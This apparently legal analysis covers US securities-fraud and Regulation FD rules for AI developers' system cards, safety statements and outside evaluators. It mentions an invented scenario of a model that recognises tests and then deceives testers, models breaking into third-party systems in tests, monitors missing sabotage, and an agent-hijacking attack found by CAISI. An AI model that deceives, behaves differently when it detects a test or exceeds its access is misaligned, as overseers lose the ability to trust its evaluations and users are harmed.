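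The rule may be more likely to be narrowed than repealed, and narrowing it could matter just as much for AI. As a fallback, the associations ask the SEC to copy a rule for banks, under which an incident is reportable only if it causes actual harm and materially disrupts or degrades the company's operations, or is reasonably likely to. This could exclude stolen weights altogether, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original running and the developer's customers notice nothing. The associations would also limit "information systems" to those within the company's control, which could exclude weights held on a cloud supplier's computers.

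## Wording safety statements so that they do not mislead

Most AI safety findings fall outside Item 1.05, and a listed developer can often withhold them until its next periodic report. Developers still publish system cards, safety policies and incident reports that no securities rule requires. Rule 10b-5 applies to all of these documents, so a company that had no duty to disclose a finding can become liable by disclosing only part of it.

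### Half-truths and pure omissions

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove six things: a material misstatement or misleading omission, scienter (an intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness), a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance on the statement, a financial loss, and a causal link between the misstatement or omission and the loss. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the complaint to identify each misleading statement and give facts that make scienter at least as likely as any innocent explanation. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss when it sues.

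Disputes about safety statements mostly concern the first two elements. In Macquarie v. Moab, the Supreme Court held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it to his parents has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth. Macquarie's shares fell 41% when the lost business came to light, according to Justia, but a large loss does not make a pure omission fraudulent.

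A developer tells the same kind of half-truth when it publishes a page about how well its model did on sabotage tests but leaves out the runs that went badly.

### The Google+ exposure

The closest precedent for AI developers concerns Google+, a social network that Google has since closed. *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Ikuta, 2021), a unanimous opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out the investors' allegations. In March 2018, Google's investigators found that a software flaw had let outside developers read private profile data since 2015. Google kept access logs for just two weeks, so it could only estimate that the flaw had exposed hundreds of thousands of people. The investigators also found other weaknesses.

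While Facebook was in the middle of a scandal over user data, Google's legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. The executives decided against disclosure.

In its quarterly report of 23 April 2018, Google's parent, Alphabet, referred investors to the risk factors in its last annual report, which warned that a security failure could damage its reputation. The quarterly report added, "There have been no material changes to our risk factors", and the July report repeated this. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the memo on 8 October. Alphabet's shares fell by $11.91, $10.75 and $53.01 on three successive days, although the Nasdaq market as a whole lost about 4% on the third.

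Rhode Island's public pension fund sued. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived the claims over the two quarterly reports. It held that a warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors when the company knows it has already happened.

An AI developer would probably use the same defences as Alphabet. Alphabet argued that Google had fixed the flaw before the first report. The court answered that the repair did not undo three years of exposure, or show that Google's security controls worked, in a business that depends on trust. Alphabet also argued that the flaw had exposed no financial or medical data, that nobody had shown any harm to users, and that revenue had kept growing. The court replied that an incident can be material without an immediate financial effect. The investors also did not need to show that executives had sold shares, because the memo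 was strong enough evidence of what the executives knew. A patched jailbreak that hurt nobody could raise the same issues if the developer's business depended on customers trusting its safeguards.

The court assumed that the allegations were true because it was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and no jury heard them. Alphabet agreed in February 2024 to pay $350 million while denying wrongdoing, according to The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Google User Data Privacy-Related Securities Suit Settles for $350 Million* (2024). That was more than twice the largest previous settlement in a shareholder suit over cybersecurity, the $149 million that the credit bureau Equifax paid in 2020.

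Besides the claims over the quarterly reports, the court let investors pursue a claim that a continuing plan to hide the problem broke the parts of Rule 10b-5 that ban fraudulent schemes. The Supreme Court left open in Macquarie whether those parts cover pure omissions. An organised plan to hide a safety finding is therefore riskier than simply not disclosing it.

Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* describes two practical lessons that lawyers drew. A company should make clear that listing a risk does not mean the risk has yet to materialise, and it should not report "no material changes" when a listed risk has materialised. The second lesson is more useful, because a general disclaimer that some listed risks "may already have occurred" gives investors very little information. A company that knows of a serious incident would be unwise to depend on such a disclaimer.

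### Risk factors after Facebook

Facebook, now Meta, faced a similar suit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and its developer also collected data about their friends. He sold some of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, which used it to profile American voters. The Guardian reported this in December 2015, but Facebook's annual report for 2016 still described misuse of its data as something that "could" harm the business. The shares fell nearly 7% on the first trading day after the full story came out in March 2018.

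In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit followed its Alphabet decision. The Supreme Court then agreed to decide whether a company must mention a past event that poses no known risk of future harm to the business (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2024), but it dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it (Mann, *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*, 2024). The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore stands, and it covers California and Washington State, where Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighbouring states, took a narrower view in an unpublished 2015 decision, reasoning that a warning about future harm generally does not mislead investors about the present.

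Facebook tried again in the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, arguing that nobody would try to deceive the market through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge rejected this argument in February 2026 (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*) because the purpose of those filings is to inform the market. Facebook also argued that investors already knew about the misuse from the press. The judge rejected that too, because the disclosure had come from newspapers and not from Facebook.

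The judge also let investors proceed with claims over statements made outside the filings, including Facebook posts, Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress, and an interview in which Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, said "No one is going to get your data that shouldn't have it". In August 2026 the investors asked the court to certify them as a class, according to MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026).

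### A technical page written for customers

The SEC's abandoned case against SolarWinds is the best guide to how a court might treat a system card. In December 2020 SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed that attackers had tampered with its main product. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). Only the claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website survived. The statement told customers that SolarWinds limited employees' access to its network and enforced a strong password policy. According to the SEC, the company had given out administrator access almost indiscriminately, and a researcher had warned it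 that the password to one server, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. SolarWinds argued that it had written the page for customers. The judge replied that false statements on public websites can support a securities fraud claim.

The judge dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts because the statements in them were too general for an investor to rely on. He also dismissed the claims over the risk factors, which described the company's particular dangers "in stark and dire terms". The SEC had wanted more detail, but the judge observed that too much could help attackers.

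The SEC also objected to the Form 8-K reports that SolarWinds filed within days of learning of the attack, in which the company said it was still investigating whether anyone had exploited the vulnerability. The judge refused to assess the company by what it learned later, and found that the reports gave investors an accurate overall picture, including that up to 18,000 customers were exposed. The shares fell more than 16% on the day of that disclosure.

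In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case. Its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's "discretion" and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. Other judges need not follow Engelmayer's reasoning about websites, but shareholders' lawyers can use it whatever the SEC's current priorities are.

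### Boeing's safety assurances

The SEC will treat an assurance about physical safety as a statement to investors, as it did with Boeing. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. According to the SEC (2022), Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew after the first crash that a flight control function called MCAS posed a continuing safety problem.

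A month after that crash, Boeing issued a press release that Muilenburg had edited and approved. It picked out the facts in an Indonesian government report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance (*SEC Brings Action Against Boeing & Former CEO*, 2022). Boeing also assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" (*Boeing to Pay $200 Million to Settle SEC Charges*, 2022). To settle the SEC's charges, Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

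The facts Boeing took from the report may all have been accurate, but Boeing's selection of them was misleading. An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing an incident post that blames a contractor's faulty test environment when the developer also knows that the model recognised that a system belonged to a real company and carried on.

The SEC's order against Boeing, quoted in *The Boeing Company* from NYU's Securities Enforcement Empirical Database, concerned a "failure to exercise reasonable care", not an intent to deceive. The SEC can bring a case based on carelessness under Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act, which covers the offer and sale of securities. Most courts do not let shareholders sue under that section, so a careless but honest developer faces more legal risk from the SEC than from a class action.

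### Applying the cases to AI documents

A system card is more like SolarWinds' Security Statement than SolarWinds' podcasts because it describes a product in enough detail for an investor to rely on. The developer cannot escape liability by saying that it wrote the card for researchers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs 2,000 tests to see whether a new model will deceive people, and it never does. In 240 runs (12%), however, the model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the test. Engineers repeat the tests with that recognition suppressed, and the model deceives the tester in 60 of 2,000 runs (3%). The company could write one of three sentences in its system card:

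- "The model did not deceive testers in any of 2,000 runs." This is literally true and badly misleading, because the company knows why the result may not hold outside the laboratory.
- "The model may behave differently when it recognises a test." This repeats Alphabet's mistake by presenting a known result as a possibility.
- "The model did not deceive testers in 2,000 runs, but it recognised the test in 240 of them. With that recognition suppressed, it deceived testers in 60 of 2,000 runs, so the first result may understate how often it would deceive users."

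The third sentence is accurate and reveals nothing that would help an attacker. The first sentence could lead to liability under Rule 10b-5 only if the result was material and a senior officer knew about it, since courts generally attribute senior officers' knowledge to the company. If nobody outside the red team knew about the repeat tests, investors would struggle to prove scienter, although the company might have a problem with its disclosure controls.

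The same approach works for other documents.

| Document | Wording that could mislead | Accurate wording | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | "We release models only after their safeguards pass our tests" | "We released one model this year before its safeguards had passed, under an exception the board approved" | SolarWinds |
| Incident post | "We have found no evidence of harm to customers" | "We have checked a tenth of our logs and found no harm to customers so far" | Alphabet, which had two weeks of logs |
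| Interview | "Nobody can get our model to help build a weapon" | "Our own testers have got past the safeguards, and we are fixing what they found" | Facebook |
| Risk factor | "Our models could break into other companies' systems" | "Our models have broken into other companies' systems in tests and could do so again" | Alphabet |

Interviews are the hardest to control because executives speak without a lawyer's draft. Downes and colleagues advise companies to vet public statements by technology and security chiefs as carefully as those of the most senior executives. The same advice applies to heads of safety. The legal "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, usually the company. But a person who knowingly spreads a false statement to investors can also be liable, and the SEC sued Brown personally.

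A system card's caveats do not automatically protect a launch post that leaves them out. Courts read a statement in context, so a post that links prominently to the full results is much safer than one that relies on readers to find the caveats deep in the system card.

### Optimism, opinions and forecasts

Courts generally ignore vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because they expect investors to discount it. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims over ten other statements in the Alphabet case, including Pichai's remark that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program". A statement can mislead only if it describes the past or present concretely. "We take safety seriously" is puffery, but "our safest model yet" is riskier because the company probably has test scores that could support or contradict it.

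The same enthusiastic phrase carries more risk after an incident than at a product launch. Boeing's claim that the 737 MAX was as safe as any airplane that has ever flown sounds like puffery, but Boeing was answering questions about a particular crash and knew of a particular danger. No court ruled on whether the claim was puffery, because Boeing settled.

Safety conclusions are often opinions, such as "we believe the model is safe to release". The Supreme Court addressed when opinions are false or misleading in Omnicare, a 2015 case about a registration statement, and the Ninth Circuit has since applied that reasoning to Rule 10b-5. An opinion can be false if the speaker does not hold it. Even a sincere opinion can mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If a company's own red team had advised against release, the company would probably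 need to disclose that advice when saying it believes the model is safe.

The 1995 Act gives forecasts more protection. Its safe harbour protects a forward-looking statement from private suits if the company identifies it as such and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The safe harbour can cover "We expect to finish safety testing by March" but not "our safeguards block 99% of attacks", which describes the present. A warning that leaves out a problem the company already knows about may not count as meaningful.

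The safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not apply to initial public offerings or to SEC enforcement. It therefore did not cover Anthropic's prospectus, but it can cover forecasts the company has made since listing. A safety framework is partly a set of promises, and courts tend to treat broad commitments as aspirations. However, a company that promises a safeguard while already planning to skip it is making a false statement about its present intentions.

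### Correcting and updating

A company that learns one of its statements was wrong when made generally has a duty to correct it. Whether it must update a statement that was right at the time is less settled. In the Abbott case, the appeals court held that later events did not oblige the company to amend its annual report, because nothing in the report was wrong when filed. Some other appeals courts recognise a narrow duty to update when investors would reasonably read a statement as a continuing commitment.

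Whether a company must revise a system card depends on why the result changed. If attackers invent a new technique six months after release, the claim about safeguards was true when the company made it, and the company probably has no duty to revise it. If researchers discover that the model had recognised the original tests, the published result was never sound, and the company should correct it if the error is material.

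Repeating an old statement counts as making a new one, so a company should check its safety claims before repeating them in a quarterly report or sales document. Under SEC guidance from 2008, old material does not become a new statement merely because it stays on a website, provided readers can tell that it is historical. Developers should therefore date their system cards and mark the versions they have replaced, because readers will take an undated page, such as one headed "Our approach to safety", to describe current practice.

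### The SEC's attention in 2026

SEC staff reviewed Anthropic's prospectus before the listing, as they do for any company going public. Chairman Paul Atkins told CNBC that he had not seen a warning like the prospectus's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" before, according to Asianet Newsable. Staff normally question a company about its disclosures and ask for changes, and Atkins did not suggest that this review went further. The SEC does not vouch for a registration statement's accuracy when it declares the statement effective.

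The part of the filing most exposed to the Alphabet rule is its warning that models could act against a user's intent, for example by gaining access to third-party systems, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Claude had already done that in tests, as Anthropic announced in July, so "could" would be incomplete if read alone. But investors would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden incidents it had published on its own website, a defense Facebook did not have. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, which covered an earlier draft of the prospectus, mentioned hacking by AI models.

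On 30 October 2026, after a sell-off in technology shares, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was watching companies' AI disclosures. Where they fall short, he said, "then enforcement will be present". Lawyers writing in National Law Review (2026) took him to be referring mainly to whether companies explain their large AI spending and expected returns. They advise companies to check claims about what their AI can do against supporting data, which would be good practice for safety claims too. Woodcock's remarks could cover a misleading system card, but they don't suggest that the SEC is preparing a case about one.

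### Whether liability discourages publication

Listing could lead AI developers to publish less about safety. In the SolarWinds case, the court let the SEC's claim over the company's most detailed public statement proceed but dismissed its claims over the vaguest ones. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a page of general commitments is safer than a hundred pages of results. Macquarie strengthens the incentive, since a developer cannot be liable for a half-truth in a report it never published. Even weak claims are expensive to fight, and Alphabet paid $350 million to settle a case without any finding against it.

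The effect may also extend to internal discussion. The memo that warned Google's executives became the main evidence that they knew. Downes and colleagues describe concern that the charges against Brown would make security officers less willing to discuss problems internally. They note the judge's observation that the SEC accused Brown of hiding risks from senior management while using his repeated warnings to management as evidence against him. Safety researchers may stop putting their concerns in writing if they expect their messages to appear in a lawsuit.

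The companies in these cases got into trouble for reassuring the public, not for being candid. SolarWinds defeated the claims about the documents in which it gave investors bad news. The scienter requirement protects a laboratory, at least against shareholders, if it honestly publishes a result that later turns out to be wrong. A system card that reports poor results gives a plaintiff little basis for a claim. Outsiders who cannot rerun the tests also have more reason to believe a company that could be sued for lying about them.

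Bundschuh and Fassbach, an insurance broker and a lawyer, doubt that detail protects a company. They studied the AI disclosures of 26 companies for 2025 and call them a "ready-made roadmap for potential plaintiffs", arguing that specific risk factors make it harder for executives to deny that they knew of a problem. This is a prediction rather than a finding about actual lawsuits, and in SolarWinds specific risk factors helped the defendant. The argument is more convincing where a company describes a danger precisely but fails to mention that it has already happened.

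The reply is the stronger argument about documents that companies publish. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about documents they never write, because liability for half-truths does not force companies to speak. The documents most likely to be lost are optional research posts about strange behaviour that nobody yet understands, because they bring a company little commercial benefit and are easy to quote in a complaint.

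There is little evidence on whether securities liability affects how much AI developers publish about safety. In 2025 Google, which had been listed for years, drew criticism for publishing a sparse model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model became available, while Anthropic, then private, published a system card of about 120 pages for Claude 4. Liability could explain the difference, but so could the two companies' habits, just as easily. Anthropic's system cards from before and after November 2026 will allow a better comparison, because the same company will have written both.

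## Sharing results with government testers and outside researchers

A developer that leaves a finding out of its system card may still share it with government testers, nonprofit evaluators or academics. These outsiders often see results before the public does, and sometimes see results the public never gets. Regulation FD, the SEC's rule against selective disclosure, mostly doesn't forbid this sharing, because the SEC designed it to stop companies from tipping off stock analysts and fund managers.

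### How Regulation FD works

The SEC first proposed a much broader rule, covering anything material that an employee with authority to speak told anyone outside the company. Most of the nearly 6,000 comment letters came from individual investors who wanted the rule, but lawyers and companies warned that it would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers and regulators. The SEC narrowed the rule in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted the final version.

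Regulation FD applies only when the speaker is a senior official of the company or another employee or agent who regularly communicates with market professionals or shareholders. Senior officials are directors, executive officers, investor relations and public relations officers, and anyone with similar functions. A red-team researcher who talks to CAISI every week is normally in neither group. The head of safety may be a senior official, because SEC rules count an officer who makes company policy as an executive officer.

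A company can't avoid Regulation FD by having a researcher pass on information, since the SEC holds the official who gave the instruction responsible. An employee who leaks a result in breach of a duty to the company does not speak for it, so the leak does not violate the rule.

The information must be material, nonpublic, and about the company or its securities. The release lists types of information that companies should check carefully, including new products, discoveries, and the gain or loss of a contract. Safety findings are not on the list, but the SEC did not mean it to be complete.

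Conversations with analysts carry the most risk. An official who privately confirms that earnings will match analysts' forecasts has probably broken the rule, even though nothing has changed. By the same reasoning, an investor relations officer should not privately assure a fund manager that the next model has passed its safety tests and will ship on time. The company also may not privately disclose a material finding by splitting it into pieces that seem immaterial. But it may give an analyst an immaterial detail, even if that detail happens to complete the analyst's understanding of the company.

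The rule restricts disclosure to four groups of covered recipients:

- brokers and dealers, and people associated with them
- investment advisers, large institutional managers, and people associated with them
- investment companies and hedge funds, and people affiliated with them
- shareholders, where the company could reasonably foresee that they would trade on the information

The AI safety world overlaps with the second and third groups. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, started a hedge fund in 2024. If a listed developer's chief executive described an unpublished test result to a fund manager like him at a safety workshop, the rule would apply as it would to any other conversation with an investor. The rule covers only disclosure to people outside the company, so it doesn't apply to disclosure to the company's own staff, even if they own shares.

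When the company must publish depends on whether the disclosure was intentional, meaning that the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and nonpublic. If the disclosure was intentional, the company must publish the same information at the same moment, so in practice it must not tell the covered recipient first. Wrongly judging information to be immaterial is reckless only if no reasonable person would have made that judgement. The SEC added that an unprepared answer to an unexpected question deserves more leniency than a written statement, and that repeated mistakes of this kind make the excuse less believable.

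After an unintentional disclosure, the company must publish the information promptly, meaning as soon as reasonably practicable. The deadline is 24 hours after a senior official realises what has happened or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. Suppose a listed developer's finance chief mentions a failed sabotage test to a fund manager, wrongly believing the company has already published it. If the general counsel discovers the mistake at 8 p.m. on Thursday 10 December 2026, the company must publish by 8 p.m. on Friday at the latest. If she discovers it at 8 p.m. on Friday, the deadline is 9:30 a.m. on Monday.

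The rule's two most important exclusions for safety work cover disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust or confidence, such as its lawyer, banker or accountant, and to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The agreement can be oral, and it can come after the disclosure if the recipient has not yet traded or passed the information on. The finance chief could therefore correct the mistake by calling the fund manager that night and getting a promise of confidentiality.

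### Applying the rule to each recipient

Government testers are not on Regulation FD's list of covered recipients. The SEC wrote that the final rule should not interfere with communications to government agencies. In a footnote about officials who own shares, it reasoned that a company talking to an agency in the ordinary course of business would not normally expect the official to trade on the conversation. An official who did trade would probably be liable for insider trading, but the company would not have breached Regulation FD. The reasoning applies to the UK AISI as well as CAISI, because it does not depend on which government employs the official.

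A government can also be an investor. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, invested in Anthropic while the company was private. If Singapore's AI safety institute tested a Claude model, the fund's stake would not make the institute's scientists likely to trade the company's shares, but the testing agreement should still stop the results from reaching the fund. The SEC has said that a confidentiality agreement with one group inside an organisation covers only that group, and that disclosure to other parts of the organisation needs its own justification.

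| Recipient | Does Regulation FD restrict disclosure? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | The company has reason to expect a particular official to trade |
| UK AISI | No | The same |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Not normally | An employee of the evaluator also works for a fund |
| Academic who owns shares | Only if trading is foreseeable | The academic agrees to confidentiality, which removes the restriction |
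| Journalist | No | The writer also works for a broker or fund |
| Rival's safety team | Not normally | The rival owns shares and could use the information to trade |

A nonprofit evaluator is outside the four groups unless its staff own shares or work for a fund. The academic who owns shares is the hardest case in the table. If she reviews a developer's biological safeguards as part of her research, owning a few shares does not make trading foreseeable, unless the company knows that she trades AI stocks based on what she learns. An academic employed part-time by a hedge fund is probably a covered recipient even if she owns no shares, while one who occasionally advises a fund is a less clear case. The company can avoid these questions by getting an express confidentiality agreement, which can be an email, before it shares anything.

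The rule doesn't cover journalists because the SEC saw their job as informing the public, so a developer can give a newspaper an advance copy of a system card. The developer needs to take a little more care with independent writers who review models before release, since some of them also manage money.

Regulation FD covers only information about the company that is speaking, so it generally does not cover a developer's warning to a rival's safety team about a flaw in the rival's own model. If the developer says its own model shares the flaw, it also reveals something about itself, and it matters whether the rival owns the developer's shares. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Regulation FD would not have applied because both companies were private at the time. The models were also already on sale,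 so neither company had to show the other an unreleased product. Joint tests of unreleased models would reveal more, and listed companies would want a confidentiality agreement first.

The SEC's staff has addressed a similar worry about cyberattacks. Gerding (2024) explained in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents* that Item 1.05 does not bar a company from privately discussing a material incident beyond what its Form 8-K disclosed. Some companies had believed otherwise after the rule took effect. A company may give extra details to suppliers, customers and other companies at risk from the same attacker. This sharing complies with Regulation FD if the details are immaterial, the recipients are not in the covered groups, or an exclusion applies. Gerding noted that it can help others fix or avoid the same problem.

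His statement was about cyber incidents and, like all staff statements, has no legal force. But the rule it interprets applies regardless of subject, so the same steps work for an evaluation result or a jailbreak.

### How the SEC has enforced the rule

The SEC has brought few cases under Regulation FD, and the best-known are about ordinary business news. In 2005 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's case against Siebel Systems, a software company. The law reports list the case under Siebert Financial, an unrelated broker. Siebel's finance chief had told investors at private meetings that sales activity was growing, and the SEC argued that this was more optimistic than the chief executive's public remarks. The judge found that the private comments added nothing material to the public ones. He criticised the agency for scrutinising verb tenses and sentence structure, and did not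 read the rule as requiring officials to repeat their public statements word for word.

The SEC had more success against AT&T. In 2016, three of the company's investor relations executives phoned analysts at about 20 firms after learning that weak smartphone sales would push revenue below forecasts. According to the SEC, they wanted the analysts to lower their estimates so that AT&T's revenue would not fall short. In September 2022 Judge Engelmayer, who later heard the SolarWinds case, rejected AT&T's claim that the regulation violated free speech and sent the dispute towards trial. AT&T settled that December for $6.25 million, then the largest penalty under the regulation, and the three executives paid $25,000 each.

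DraftKings, an online betting company, paid $200,000 in September 2024 over a social media post. In July 2023, before the company had published its results, its public relations firm used the chief executive's accounts to say that DraftKings was seeing "really strong growth" in states where it already operated. The firm deleted the post within about half an hour, but the deadline for publishing the information still applied, and DraftKings did not publish it until it reported earnings a week later.

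None of the three companies in these cases was talking to a government agency or a researcher, so the cases should reassure a safety team that shares results with testers. Executives have more reason for caution, because they may discuss the same results with investors and post about them online.

Shareholders cannot sue over a breach of Regulation FD alone because, under Rule 102, failing to publish something that only this regulation required does not breach Rule 10b-5. A company that breaches the regulation also keeps its right to use short-form registration. The SEC added these protections because companies said that fear of lawsuits would stop them talking to outsiders at all. Other claims remain possible if the company's published account is misleading, or if an insider shares information in exchange for a personal benefit. The SEC can seek fines or court orders against the company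 and the individuals responsible.

### Testing agreements with governments

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results.

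OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testing can find problems that developers miss. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later tested the released product. It found two security weaknesses that it at first thought attackers could not exploit. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, in which hostile text takes over the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

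In an arrangement like this, the company and the testers both share information, but Regulation FD covers only what the company shares. At first that is mainly the unreleased model, whose abilities and launch date might be material at a company like Anthropic. CAISI then reports its findings to the company, which has to judge whether they are material, as it would with its own red team's work.

A test result does not become public just because a government agency knows about it. Under the release, information is nonpublic until the company or somebody else has made it available to investors generally. Federal officials generally may not reveal confidential business information that they learn at work. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts confidential commercial information. A test result can therefore remain material nonpublic information for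 years after the government receives it.

In June 2026, CAISI was told to stop publishing its evaluation reports. The developer may still share models with CAISI, but investors have lost one way to learn what CAISI found. The choice to publish now rests largely with the company, which may benefit from staying silent.

Boasting about government testing is also riskier for companies now, because their account could be the only public one. Suppose a system card reports that CAISI tested the model before release but omits that the agency's testers broke through the safeguards in a day. When CAISI published its own reports, a reader might have learned the rest. Without such a report, investors could reasonably take the company's sentence as a sign that the tests went well. If the result was material, the statement would be a half-truth of the kind Rule 10b-5 covers. The company could describe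 the outcome in a sentence, without the technical details, or not mention the test.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Government testers usually see a particular model for a limited time, while embedded evaluators see much more. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives outsiders deep access because it cannot publish all of its safety information, some of which would help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets. The evaluators are to report their evidence and conclusions instead. They need to be independent, which includes owning no equity in the company they evaluate. That condition also keeps them out of the shareholder group under Regulation FD.

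Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Despite this access, the six are still outsiders under Regulation FD. A listed company that grants such access should therefore have an express confidentiality agreement with each researcher, because over several months they are almost certain to learn something material.

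CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic ended up with three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

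OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all research organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices, without approval | Narrowly defined categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
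| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | Anything, by withholding approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected evaluations, over six weeks | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |

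METR's work at OpenAI covers a single large training run, and the two have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it plans to publish some. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

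In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

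The agreements still give the assessors some protection, though the criticism about access is fair. Apollo can tell readers when a redaction weakens its case, which makes it harder to hide a finding. Investors could learn nearly as much from an assessor's refusal to vouch for something as from a result.

Regulation FD does not apply to OpenAI's agreements while the company is private. If OpenAI lists, the confidentiality terms should satisfy the rule, but two other terms would matter to investors. One bars Transluce from publishing results on models used only inside OpenAI, which are the results most likely to reveal a coming delay. Under the other, the board-level Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, will receive Transluce's complete findings. At a listed company, a bad result sent to such a committee would be evidence that the leadership knew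 about it.

The other term bars Apollo from publishing information from its discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. The process may slow Apollo down, but a listed company's formal attestation could also count as the company's own statement. If its officers knew the attestation was false and the point was material, the company could face a fraud claim.

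Other listed developers will need to settle similar terms. According to UA.News, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under this accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

### When an evaluator publishes first

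METR has published criticism of a company that gave it information. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim, in a February 2026 risk report, that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR pointed out that this conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to tell models apart. Anthropic was private then, and a weakness in its reasoning might not have been material anyway. A report that the safeguards on its best-selling model do not work would more likely be material.

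Suppose an evaluator embedded at a listed developer publishes a report finding that the company's monitoring system misses a third of the model's attempts at sabotage. The company has not breached Regulation FD, because the evaluator is not speaking on its behalf and everyone can read the report at the same time. Form 8-K does not require the company to respond either, unless the report triggers another event listed on the form.

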